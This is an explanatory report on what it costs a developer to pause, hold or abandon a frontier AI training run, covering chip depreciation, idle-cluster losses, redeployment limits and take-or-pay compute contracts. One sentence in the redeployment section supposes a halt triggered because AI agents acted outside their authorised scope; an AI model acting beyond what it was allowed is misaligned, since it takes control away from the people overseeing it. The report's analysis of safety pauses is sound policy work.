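# The economic and competitive costs of stopping a frontier AI training run midway

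## What stops when a training run stops

A frontier AI training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Stopping it early costs money even if nothing breaks, because the chips keep losing value and the bills for them still fall due. Rival developers also keep training. Some developers have nonetheless promised to stop if a model in training turns out to be dangerous, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. The cost of a stop depends mostly on how long it lasts and how the chips are used in the meantime.

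### Training runs, clusters and checkpoints

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that recent frontier training runs take around 10^26 elementary calculations. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, one run would take about 400 million years. Developers finish in months because they divide the work over a cluster, a large group of chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) wired together to act as one machine.

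Training a frontier model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training run is one continuous effort in either stage.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pretraining does, because the cluster spends much of its time generating attempts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about this stage. An idle hour costs the same rent in both stages, but less computation is lost during reinforcement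 learning.

*MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling pretraining performance, points out that a single failed GPU can halt the whole job because the chips in a cluster work in step. Developers therefore save checkpoints at regular intervals. Each checkpoint is a copy of the model and the training state from which the run can restart. After a crash, the cluster has to repeat whatever it computed since the last checkpoint. A developer who stops on purpose can save a checkpoint first and lose no computation.

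### Halting conditions

A halting condition is a rule, set in advance, that requires the developer to stop training if testing produces a specified finding. For example, a developer might test its model every two weeks and, if the model can break into a simulated company network without human help, stop training until an outside reviewer confirms that the developer's safeguards are adequate.

Published safety policies contain the elements of such rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes existing policies as setting capability thresholds above which a developer must add protections. It proposes that developers also write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, before any major go/no-go decision. The paper's sketch of a safety case allows for further training using up to 10% of the pretraining compute,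 beyond which the developer must prepare a new safety case. This requirement is weaker than a duty to stop, and the paper focuses more on releasing models than on training them. Anthropic's policy for a time went further and promised a pause.

### Four kinds of interruption

Restarts after hardware faults are by far the most common interruption. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta still kept the cluster on useful training more than 90% of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95–97% useful training time on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Most of these faults clear automatically, but some need investigation. Engineers on the larger job traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and the investigations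 took from several hours to several days.

Interruptions are harder to manage on larger clusters. For about 100,000 GPUs, *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a failure every 18 minutes, a stall of about 10 minutes after each failure, and a checkpoint every 100 training steps of roughly 20 seconds each. Checkpoints are therefore about 33 minutes apart, and a failure typically occurs before the next one. Engineers working at this scale are looking for ways to replace a failed machine without restarting everything else. Still, a frontier developer already stops and restarts its runs hundreds of times, so the mechanics of stopping are not the obstacle.

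A pause is a deliberate stop in which the developer saves the model's state and intends to resume training. If the developer knows roughly when training will resume, it can redeploy the chips until then, using them for other work such as serving customers or running smaller experiments.

A hold has no end date. The developer lifts it only when stated requirements are met, so the hypothetical halting condition above would produce a hold, not a pause. Both leave the same checkpoint on disk, but a hold is harder to plan around, because a developer that might get permission to resume next week or next quarter does not know whether to keep the cluster free.

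Abandonment means that the run never resumes. It also happens in the ordinary course of business. Denain and Wu count models that a company trains but never releases among the normal uses of research computing. A long enough hold can also turn into abandonment. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense (central estimate 8.6 months, 90% interval 6.1 to 14.2), because a developer that started later would have better algorithms and chips. Months on hold count toward that limit much as months of training do, so a five-month run that is put on hold for another six may no longer be worth finishing.

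### What a run costs, and on what

The most detailed public breakdown comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, written at Epoch AI and Stanford. Since chips outlast any one run, they charge the run only for the value that the chips lose while working on it. They assume that a chip's value falls by about 28% a year as newer hardware offers more computing per dollar. Their approximation is:

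amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate of decline. By this method, with energy added, training GPT-4 used up about $40 million worth of hardware and energy. But the hardware cost about $800 million to buy outright, and somebody had to finance that before the run could begin.

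For the final training run of a frontier model, the average split was:

| Component | Share of hardware and energy cost |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% |
| Other server parts, including the seller's markup | 29% |
| Network connecting the servers | 17% |
| Energy | 9% |

That table excludes staff costs. Cottier and colleagues included them for only four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), for which they counted the cost of all development, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of that total, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. The staff share is the least certain of these figures because it includes company equity, which is hard to value, and relies on guesses about how much of their time listed contributors gave to the project.

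Of these costs, a developer saves only energy by switching the chips off. The hardware loses value whether or not it runs, and the researchers still have to be paid. A halt therefore avoids at most about a tenth of the hourly hardware and energy cost. The imbalance is similar for whole data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an up-front cost of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site and an operating cost of $0.9 billion a year.

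All of this describes models released by the end of 2023. The newest detailed estimate for a single run is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one hour's use of an Nvidia H100 chip). Two methods, one based on rental prices and the other on depreciation plus power, gave the same dollar figure. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because both start from the same estimate of chip use, which relies on vague public statements by xAI.

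No comparable figure seems to be public for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, still shows the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The true record is probably higher. Cottier and colleagues found costs growing 2.4-fold a year, a trend that passes $1 billion by 2027. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, training data and training time of several of their largest models.

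Company accounts offer a rough cross-check. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took about 10% of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If similar shares held at Anthropic, all its final runs together would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months. Because the ratios come from other firms, this estimate is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

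If the final run takes a tenth or a fifth of a developer's research computing, a halt that covers only that run leaves most of the research going. A halt that also covers experiments and other training stops much more, so a halting condition needs to specify which activities it covers.

### One run, four bills

A hypothetical run the size of Grok 4's, on 100,000 H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour, would last a little over 100 days and cost about $4.8 million a day. The figures below cover only computing costs, not anything the developer loses because its model arrives late.

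| Interruption | What happens | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 10 minutes' stall, 17 minutes of work repeated | $90,000 |
| Pause, chips idle | Two weeks with no other work | $67 million |
| Pause, chips redeployed | Two weeks of other work worth three quarters as much | $17 million |
| Hold | 100 days with the cluster standing ready | $480 million |
| Abandonment | Run ends halfway, chips start other work at once | $245 million already spent, little idle time |

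The 17 minutes is half the interval between checkpoints in the *PHOENIX* figures. The other assumptions are illustrative, and the cost depends heavily on them. A developer that redeploys its cluster during a hold pays far less than $480 million. If a developer abandons the run and needs a month to find other work for the cluster, it pays for that month as well.

If this run spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, as the 32,000-GPU job did, ordinary breakdowns would waste $15–25 million of computing by the end, as much as a complete stop of three to five days. A developer that budgets for those breakdowns should also be able to afford the computing cost of a safety pause of the same length.

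The $245 million in the last row is a sunk cost. The developer had spent it before deciding whether to stop, and can't recover it either way. A developer that abandons the run loses the chance to finish the half-trained model for another $245 million, but keeps the salvage value, which is whatever the unfinished model and the work behind it are still worth and is subtracted from that loss.

### Committed cost, capacity loss and delay cost

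Committed cost is money the developer owes whether or not the run continues. The clearest example is rent on a long contract. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Stopping the run changes only what the developer gets for that money.

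Capacity loss is the value lost when computing time goes unused or to less valuable work because the run stopped. In the example, it is $67 million if the chips stand idle for two weeks and $17 million if they do work three quarters as valuable. Adding two weeks' rent to either figure would count the same chips twice, which is an easy mistake to make because only the rent appears on an invoice.

Delay cost is what the developer loses because the finished model arrives later: sales, customers who choose a competitor, and perhaps its lead. It has no fixed relation to the price of computing. A two-week delay might cost almost nothing in a quiet quarter but a great deal if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

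For a developer that halts, these losses come from unused chips, contract fees, lost time and ageing work. Ageing is the least visible because the checkpoint itself does not change. Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so the same result takes a third of the computing a year later. On that estimate, if a half-trained model cost $245 million, a competitor could match it six months later for about $140 million, even with the same chips at the same rent.

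## The cost of an idle cluster

A developer that pauses a training run loses the use of its chips, while its payments for them stay the same. Owners have already bought their chips, and renters mostly sign for six months or longer, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip market. People often price a pause by multiplying the cluster's daily bill by the number of idle days, but the developer would have paid that bill anyway.

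Suppose two weeks of a cluster cost $84 million, and the training it would have done in that time is worth the same. A developer that pauses and leaves the chips idle still pays the $84 million but loses the training, so it is $84 million worse off than if it had kept training. Adding $84 million of wasted rent to $84 million of lost training gives $168 million, which counts the same loss twice.

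The rent is still a reasonable price for the lost time, since it is roughly what the developer would pay to replace it. But if training resumes and finishes two weeks late, the developer needs the cluster for two more weeks. Adding the rent for those weeks would count the same cost twice, because the estimate already includes the cost of making up the lost time.

Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of training runs in two ways, once from depreciation and energy and once from rental prices, and never add the two. Rental prices gave figures about twice as high on average. The researchers expected this method to overestimate costs, because large developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements. An owner and a renter could therefore value the same idle fortnight very differently. Current market rent is the better measure for a pause, because it reflects what the time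 is worth now rather than what the owner once paid.

The value of the lost time should also leave out the finished model's profits, which belong to delay cost.

The daily bill equals the capacity loss only if every chip is idle and the contract price matches the market price. The loss is smaller if the developer can find other work for the chips, sublet them, or cancel the contract.

### An example with 100,000 chips

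All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour costs $6 million a day, or $84 million for 14 days. If the developer moves 70% of the capacity to work that is as valuable as the training was, it loses the other 30%, or about $25 million. In general:

capacity loss = cost of the idle time × (1 − share redeployed × relative value of the new work)

The relative value is 1 if the new work is worth as much as the training, and 0.5 if it is worth half as much. It will rarely exceed 1, because a developer with more valuable work for the chips would probably have switched them to it before the pause.

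| Share of capacity redeployed | New work equally valuable | Worth three quarters as much | Worth half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $84 million | $84 million | $84 million |
| 50% | $42 million | $53 million | $63 million |
| 70% | $25 million | $40 million | $55 million |
| 90% | $8 million | $27 million | $46 million |

The loss from a pause depends on both the share of chips given new work and the value of that work. Filling 70% of the cluster with work worth half as much as the paused run is no better than filling 35% with work of equal value. A developer that reports its cluster as "90% busy" during a pause may still have lost more than half the value of the cluster's work.

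The table's figures also depend on the chips switching to other work at once. If the move takes three days, the developer loses $18 million before any new work starts and $1.8 million a day after that, for a total of about $38 million instead of $25 million. Redeployment therefore helps little in a pause of a few days. It helps most in long pauses, provided the developer knows they will be long.

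### Current prices

A rate of $2.50 an hour is close to what an H100 rented for in early 2026. SemiAnalysis put the price on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 by 28 November 2026 and the newer B200 at $9.52. EconoTimes does not explain how it derives these "implied" prices, so they are best used as a cross-check. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its list price for an H100 without a long contract to $4.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

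| Price used | Per chip-hour | 14 days idle | 70% redeployed at equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $57 million | $17 million |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $79 million | $24 million |
| H100, implied price, November 2026 | $2.95 | $99 million | $30 million |
| H100, Nebius list price, October 2026 | $4.50 | $151 million | $45 million |
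| B200, implied price, November 2026 | $9.52 | $320 million | $96 million |

Each row shows the cost of 100,000 chips, but a B200 does much more computing than an H100, so the last row describes a far more powerful cluster. The four H100 prices differ partly because they are different kinds of price. List prices apply to small, flexible rentals, and providers change them only occasionally. Large developers privately negotiate contracts for tens of thousands of chips over four or five years, and those prices rarely become public. SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly index, which its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes as a weighted average of quotes from clouds and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. For a frontier developer, a contract price is probably the closest guide.

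A developer's own contract price can also mislead, because it understates the loss when rents have risen since signing. A developer that locked in $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 would be billed $57 million for two idle weeks in November 2026, but replacing those hours would have cost nearly $100 million.

Depreciation has the same weakness. Accountants typically write chips down in equal steps over about six years. But in October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every model it tracked were between 9% and 143% higher than if they had fallen on that schedule, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for the H100 had risen 35% since January. An owner that used the depreciation charge to estimate the cost of an idle week would have underestimated the loss.

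An owner that switched off 100,000 H100s for two weeks would save about 42 gigawatt-hours, based on the rate of energy use that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $3.4 million, or about 4% of the $84 million. A renter paying a flat hourly price would save nothing by doing the same.

### What limits redeployment

A training cluster can do other work, but often less well. The hardest constraint is how its chips share memory. To serve customers, a developer must hold the whole model in the memory of chips that exchange data quickly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs at least 13 of them. Servers commonly hold eight, so the model must be split over two servers, and data crosses the slower network between them. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives 900 gigabytes a second for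 the fast links within a small group of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200), and uses 50 gigabytes a second for the wider network.

SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's newest systems, which join 72 chips by fast links, work best for serving very large models, while H100s can still give the best value for training. A developer that pauses a training run on H100s may therefore get less from serving a very large model on them than on newer chips, even if customers are waiting. It would do better to use the H100s for smaller models or research experiments.

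Reinforcement learning needs equipment that a pretraining cluster may lack. Models practise in simulated environments that run on ordinary processors, and *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) includes extra machines for these environments among the costs of a cluster.

How quickly chips can be moved between jobs depends on the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. A scheduler can stop low-priority jobs when a more important one needs the machines. Epoch AI notes that spare machines can run such interruptible jobs until they are needed to replace failed ones, though how well this works depends on the scheduler. A developer that pauses a training run needs the same arrangement on a far larger scale, and the work it runs in the meantime must be able to stop at short notice so that training can resume.

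Security concerns can prevent a developer from using an idle cluster for other work, even when the hardware is suitable. A developer has good reason to keep a cluster holding an unreleased model off the internet, but serving customers requires outside connections. Before moving the cluster to customer work, engineers would have to remove the model, or isolate it and check that the isolation works. If the developer stopped the run because agents had acted outside their authorised scope, it may also want to leave some machines untouched for the investigation. Outsiders cannot easily estimate how much capacity these precautions tie up.

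To reuse the chips from a halted run, a developer needs other work waiting. A broad halting condition leaves less of it, since a rule that stops all work with the most capable models also stops many of the experiments that could have used the chips. A developer with nothing else to run can try to sublet, and SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them in early 2026. But most large cloud companies prefer rentals of at least a year. Two weeks on a cluster is hard to sell, and a hold with no end date is harder, because the developer can't say how long the chips will be available.

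### Whether developers were short of chips in 2026

In early 2026 SemiAnalysis asked cloud companies for as few as 64 H100s or H200s and found that half of the companies were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The venture investor Tunguz quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute." A developer that short of compute can use a pause in training to run some of the projects it had turned down. Friar's remark doesn't indicate how much those projects were worth, though, and they had been passed over for other uses of the chips.

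By late November the evidence was mixed. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut the hourly price of Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and that Anthropic returned some chips. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, traces the report of the price cut to a SemiAnalysis note and points out that five weeks earlier Elon Musk had described relentless demand for the same capacity. *周末鬼故事多一則？*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, relays reports from The Information that some AI companies had rented too much capacity and were reselling it, and that prices on multi-year contracts had fallen sharply. One broker had expected AI companies to start renting out their clusters between training runs, which is close to what a developer with a paused run would want to do.

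But the same article cites TechCrunch, which found that the main price indexes had stayed fairly stable. These indexes draw mostly on data from smaller cloud companies, so they are a poor guide to the giants that account for most demand. Some firms may also have held too many chips while others still wanted them. On this evidence, the shortage had eased by December but had not clearly ended.

The reported SpaceX cut gives a rough idea of how much rent a developer might recover by subletting. A developer that rented at $15.50 and sublet at $11 would get back about 71% of its rent if it found a tenant immediately.

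A shortage of chips may reduce the computing cost of a pause, because it makes other work for the cluster easier to find, even though it raises the price of each lost hour. The following figures for the 100,000 H100s are assumed. In a tight market, where an H100 costs $2.95 an hour and the developer moves 90% of its capacity to work that is 90% as valuable, a two-week pause costs $19 million. In a slack market, at $1.70 an hour and with only 30% of the capacity moved to work half as valuable, the same pause costs $49 million. The tight-market price would have to reach about $7.60 an hour for the two losses to be equal.

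The cost of an idle cluster depends on what the developer can earn by using it for other work. During 2026 chip rents rose, while the price of tokens, the units of text developers charge for, fell steeply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. A developer that used a paused cluster to serve customers would earn less per token, even though renting equivalent chips would cost more. The value of research experiments does not depend on token prices, so they may be the better use even when customers are waiting.

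### Stopping and starting again

The stop itself costs very little. Nanos and colleagues estimate the cost of a crash roughly as follows, when a spare machine is ready to take over:

cost of a crash = (time to notice + half the checkpoint interval + start-up time) × chips in the job × price per chip-hour

The calculation includes the repair time for the failed machine and any others that go down with it. It also includes half the checkpoint interval, because a crash can come at any moment between two saves and the job repeats that much work on average.

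A planned stop avoids all of this except the start-up time, which Nanos and colleagues put at 10 to 15 minutes. That time costs $42,000 to $63,000 on the 100,000-chip cluster, less than 0.1% of the cost of two idle weeks.

Meta's record for Llama 3 in 2024 remains one of the fullest public accounts of unplanned stops. Epoch AI used it to work out how often a developer should save. If saving takes *c* seconds, the interval between saves is *t* and the average time between failures is *M*, then:

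share of time lost ≈ *c*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when *t* = √(2*cM*). For Llama 3, with about 2.4 seconds per save and a failure every three hours, the best interval is about four minutes and the loss is about 2.1%.

This formula leaves out start-up time. If restarting after each of Meta's interruptions took 10 to 15 minutes, lost time would rise by 5–8 percentage points, to roughly 7–10%. That is consistent with Meta's report that the cluster did useful training more than 90% of the time. Meta also had routine planned interruptions, updating software on the cluster about once a day, a few machines at a time. Epoch AI notes that such updates require a saved checkpoint.

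On a cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip, restarts of 10 to 15 minutes would take up a quarter to a third of the time. A developer can avoid that by restoring the run from copies of the model state in other chips' memory, as Google DeepMind has described doing for Gemini. A developer that can do this already has much of what it needs to make a planned stop quickly.

Newer figures suggest that many clusters do worse than Meta's. With its default settings, SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* estimates that a cluster of 5,184 GPUs would have 149 interruptions a month with a good provider and 249 with a weaker one. Downtime would take 12.9% of the computing in the first case and 27.7% in the second, equal to a complete stop of about four or eight days a month. The calculator probably overstates what a frontier developer would lose, because its estimates imply that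 chips fail two to three times as often as Meta's did, and the losses are far above the 3–5% on the 32,000-GPU job. Newer hardware may be less dependable, however. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists unreliability among the problems of Nvidia's 72-chip systems.

Cloud companies also keep some machines idle on purpose, as spares in case others break down. Experienced providers told Nanos and colleagues that they hold back 2–6% of their machines for this. On 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour, such a reserve would cost $12–36 million over a 100-day run. The upper end exceeds the $25 million cost of the two-week pause with 70% of the capacity redeployed.

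A long pause can make restarting harder. If the developer gets the same machines back with the same settings, it may need little more than the usual start-up and some tests. If it must resume on a different cluster, engineers have to tune the new network, and new machines tend to fail more often in their first weeks. Customers of Amazon's cloud told Nanos and colleagues that such tuning can take several engineers weeks or months, often with the entire cluster set aside for it. Setting aside 100,000 chips for one week would cost $42 million, more than the developer saved by moving half its capacity to work worth three quarters as much.

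## Compute contracts that must be paid whether or not the chips are used

Developers rent much of their computing under take-or-pay contracts, in which they pay for an agreed quantity whether or not they use it. Stopping a run does not increase these payments, but they may limit how long a developer can afford to stop, because they continue while the unfinished model earns nothing.

### How the contracts work

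The buyer reserves a set number of chips for a fixed term at an agreed price. A developer that reserves 100,000 chips for five years at $2.50 per chip-hour owes about $2.2 billion a year, or $11 billion over the term.

Billing normally starts when the seller delivers working chips, which can be long after the contract is signed. In its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out AI chips, lists several things that could reduce what its customers pay, including late delivery, credits for poor service, and CoreWeave's right to resell reserved capacity. Of these three, only resale could help a developer that has stopped training for its own reasons, because the other two protect customers when CoreWeave fails to perform.

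Many buyers also pay part of the price in advance. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, money billed for services it had yet to provide. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months, roughly two and a half times its revenue for that quarter. A developer might therefore have to pay during a hold for chips it will not receive until the following year.

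Companies disclose much less in their accounts about how these contracts end. A buyer in a take-or-pay contract generally cannot leave just because it no longer needs the goods. If it stops paying, it defaults, and the seller can cut off service and claim the remaining fees. Whether the seller must reduce that claim by what it earns from a new customer depends on the contract and the governing law.

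### What CoreWeave and Oracle report

Customers with committed contracts provided 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The company had another $98.8 billion of signed business still to deliver. It expected to earn 36% of that within two years, 39% in the two years after that, and the rest in the three years after that. On this schedule, CoreWeave would wait an average of about three years to earn each dollar.

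Individual contracts run longer. CoreWeave's annual report for 2025, as quoted on the web page *Primary documents*, describes an agreement with OpenAI that runs from May 2025 to May 2031 and one with Meta from September 2025 to December 2031. Both last about six years, most of a chip's useful life.

CoreWeave's backlog, a slightly broader measure, had grown to $132.5 billion by the end of September. TradingPedia's *CoreWeave Surges 14% on Strong Earnings and Guidance Hike* (2026) adds that CoreWeave expected to begin delivering more than half of it by the end of the year. Customers had therefore promised tens of billions of dollars for capacity that would not start until 2027 or later.

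CoreWeave depends on very few buyers. One unnamed customer provided 45% of its revenue in the first quarter, and another provided 20%. A year earlier, a single customer provided 72%. The largest customer's share of the backlog also fell, from 85% to no more than 35% during 2025, according to Alpha Spread, a site that summarises company results. Still, if the 45% customer had stopped paying, CoreWeave would have lost about $935 million of revenue in a quarter when it already made an operating loss.

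Oracle reported a larger amount, $664 billion of signed business yet to be delivered, for the quarter that ended in August 2026. This includes more than $30 billion of AI cloud contracts added in that quarter. The total covers all of Oracle's customers and products, so it doesn't measure what AI developers owe.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic owe

The best available total for either developer is Anthropic's. About $415 billion of the $518 billion in its IPO filing is unavoidable, or over $40 billion a year. That is more than twice Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in the first half of 2026.

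OpenAI has no comparable public total. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relays a Financial Times report on a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. It showed that OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI had told investors about $600 billion in February, although the figures may not cover the same things. Both are plans, and OpenAI could cut any part it has not yet signed for.

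Some of the individual contracts are public. The figures from 2025 in this table may have changed since.

| Commitment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all computing, over a decade | At least $518 billion, about 80% unavoidable | Company filing, reported by the press |
| OpenAI to Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed, announced October 2025 |
| OpenAI to Amazon | $38 billion | Signed, announced November 2025 |
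| OpenAI to CoreWeave, one agreement, to May 2031 | Up to $6.5 billion | Signed, in CoreWeave's annual report |
| OpenAI to Oracle, over about five years | $300 billion | Press report, September 2025 |
| OpenAI, all computing and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | $856 billion | Plan, reported by the press |

These amounts overlap. OpenAI's plan presumably includes its payments to Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Oracle until 2030, and Oracle's $664 billion includes whatever OpenAI has promised it. If the press report about Oracle is right and the contract still stands, OpenAI accounts for close to half of Oracle's undelivered business. Amounts described as "up to" a figure are maximums, so the guaranteed payments may be lower.

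### Why sellers demand these terms

Sellers borrow against the contracts to build the data centres. CoreWeave assigns a customer's contract to a subsidiary, which borrows money, buys chips and repays the loan from the customer's fees. The lenders have a claim on the chips and the fees. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave owed $11.8 billion on such loans.

Under CoreWeave's newest loan at that date, the subsidiary can borrow up to $8.5 billion, depending partly on whether its projected income covers the repayments. It must also keep enough cash to cover about three months of interest, principal and running costs. With a few exceptions, the lenders can't pursue the rest of CoreWeave if the subsidiary fails to pay, so the customer's promise to pay provides much of their protection.

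That promise makes borrowing cheaper. CoreWeave paid an effective rate of about 7% on this loan and about 10% on its ordinary unsecured bonds, a difference of about $255 million a year in interest on $8.5 billion. The contract probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the lenders also have a claim on the chips, and some of CoreWeave's older contract-backed loans cost more than its bonds.

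CoreWeave can hardly afford to release a customer from a contract. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid $846 million in net interest, four times its operating income. International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) puts its total debt at $46.9 billion. Its own commitments also last longer than those of many of its customers. It rents most of its buildings, and by March it had signed leases worth another $40.7 billion that had not yet begun, with terms of five to sixteen years.

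Nvidia has promised to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, under a $6.3 billion take-or-pay order that runs to April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. This guarantee would not obviously help a developer that halts a training run, because the developer's reserved chips count as sold even when idle.

Oracle's customers directly finance part of its construction. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* puts capital spending for the quarter at $28.45 billion, or $17.97 billion after customer prepayments, so customers covered about 37% of it. A buyer that has already paid for part of the equipment is even less likely to get its money back by stopping a training run.

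Lenders can accept shorter customer contracts. In the third quarter, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan, its first designed for them. A developer with a shorter contract would owe less during a long pause in training, but CoreWeave didn't give the interest rate in its announcement, so it's unclear how much more, if anything, shorter contracts cost to finance.

### The precedent in natural gas

American pipeline companies bought natural gas under take-or-pay contracts long before AI developers used them for computing. The economists Scott Masten and Keith Crocker analysed these contracts in *Efficient Adaptation in Long-Term Contracts* (1985). Once a producer has drilled a well and a pipeline company has connected it, each depends on the other, and a long contract spares them from renegotiating every year. But another buyer may later have a better use for the gas.

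Masten and Crocker argued that take-or-pay can deal with this if the buyer's payment for unused gas equals the producer's loss. The buyer then refuses delivery only when the gas is worth more elsewhere. In its simplest form:

share of the price due on unused units = 1 − (value to the seller of the unused unit ÷ contract price)

Suppose a developer has reserved chips at $2.50 an hour and the cloud company could rent them to someone else for $2.00. The formula gives a payment of 20%, or 50 cents. If the developer's best remaining use for the chips is worth $1.50 an hour, it loses $1.00 by keeping them and only 50 cents by giving them up, so it gives them up. If it has to pay the full $2.50 either way, it will keep the chips even for work worth 10 cents an hour.

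By this reasoning, full payment is efficient only if unused chips are worth nothing to the seller, which was largely untrue for much of 2026. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reported in August that CoreWeave had no capacity left to sell. A whole frontier cluster would be harder to re-rent at two weeks' notice, but the strict terms seem to reflect lenders' need for predictable income more than what a seller would lose by re-renting. Masten and Crocker found a similar distortion in gas, where price controls prevented producers from charging more, so they demanded larger guaranteed purchases instead.

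If a pipeline company paid for gas it didn't take, its contract usually let it take the same quantity later at little or no extra charge, often within five years. The producer could offer this because the gas was still in the ground.

Unused chip time can't be stored, so to offer the same right, a cloud company would have to provide extra chips later or extend the contract. By then it might have promised the capacity to someone else. The chips would also be older. If their rental value fell by 28% a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues assume for hardware prices, two weeks worth $84 million now would be worth about $60 million in a year and $16 million in five years. A right to make up the time soon is therefore worth far more than two weeks added to the end of a five-year contract.

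No public compute contract appears to contain such a right. This is weak evidence, because developers and cloud companies keep most of their large contracts private. The nearest known equivalent is CoreWeave's right to resell some reserved capacity. CoreWeave treats it as a possible reduction in what customers pay, which suggests the original customer gets some credit for a resale. But because the right belongs to CoreWeave, a developer may be unable to make it look for another customer.

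### How a fee owed anyway can affect the decision

A developer with unlimited credit would ignore the fee when deciding whether to stop. Real developers can run out of money. Suppose one has $4 billion in cash and the following monthly budget:

| Monthly item | Before the new model | After the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Take-or-pay fees | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
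| Other costs | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Change in cash | −$0.4 billion | +$0.2 billion |

If the model is four months from release, the developer's cash falls to $2.4 billion before it starts to recover. A two-week pause lowers that minimum to $2.2 billion. If the developer puts the run on hold for a year, release is sixteen months away and reaching it takes $6.4 billion. The developer runs out of cash after ten months, while the run is still on hold.

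Suppose half of the take-or-pay fees cover the training cluster, and the developer could return that cluster and stop paying for it. It would save $750 million a month, which would turn its deficit into a surplus and let it keep the run on hold for as long as necessary. The fee therefore limits how long the developer can afford to stop.

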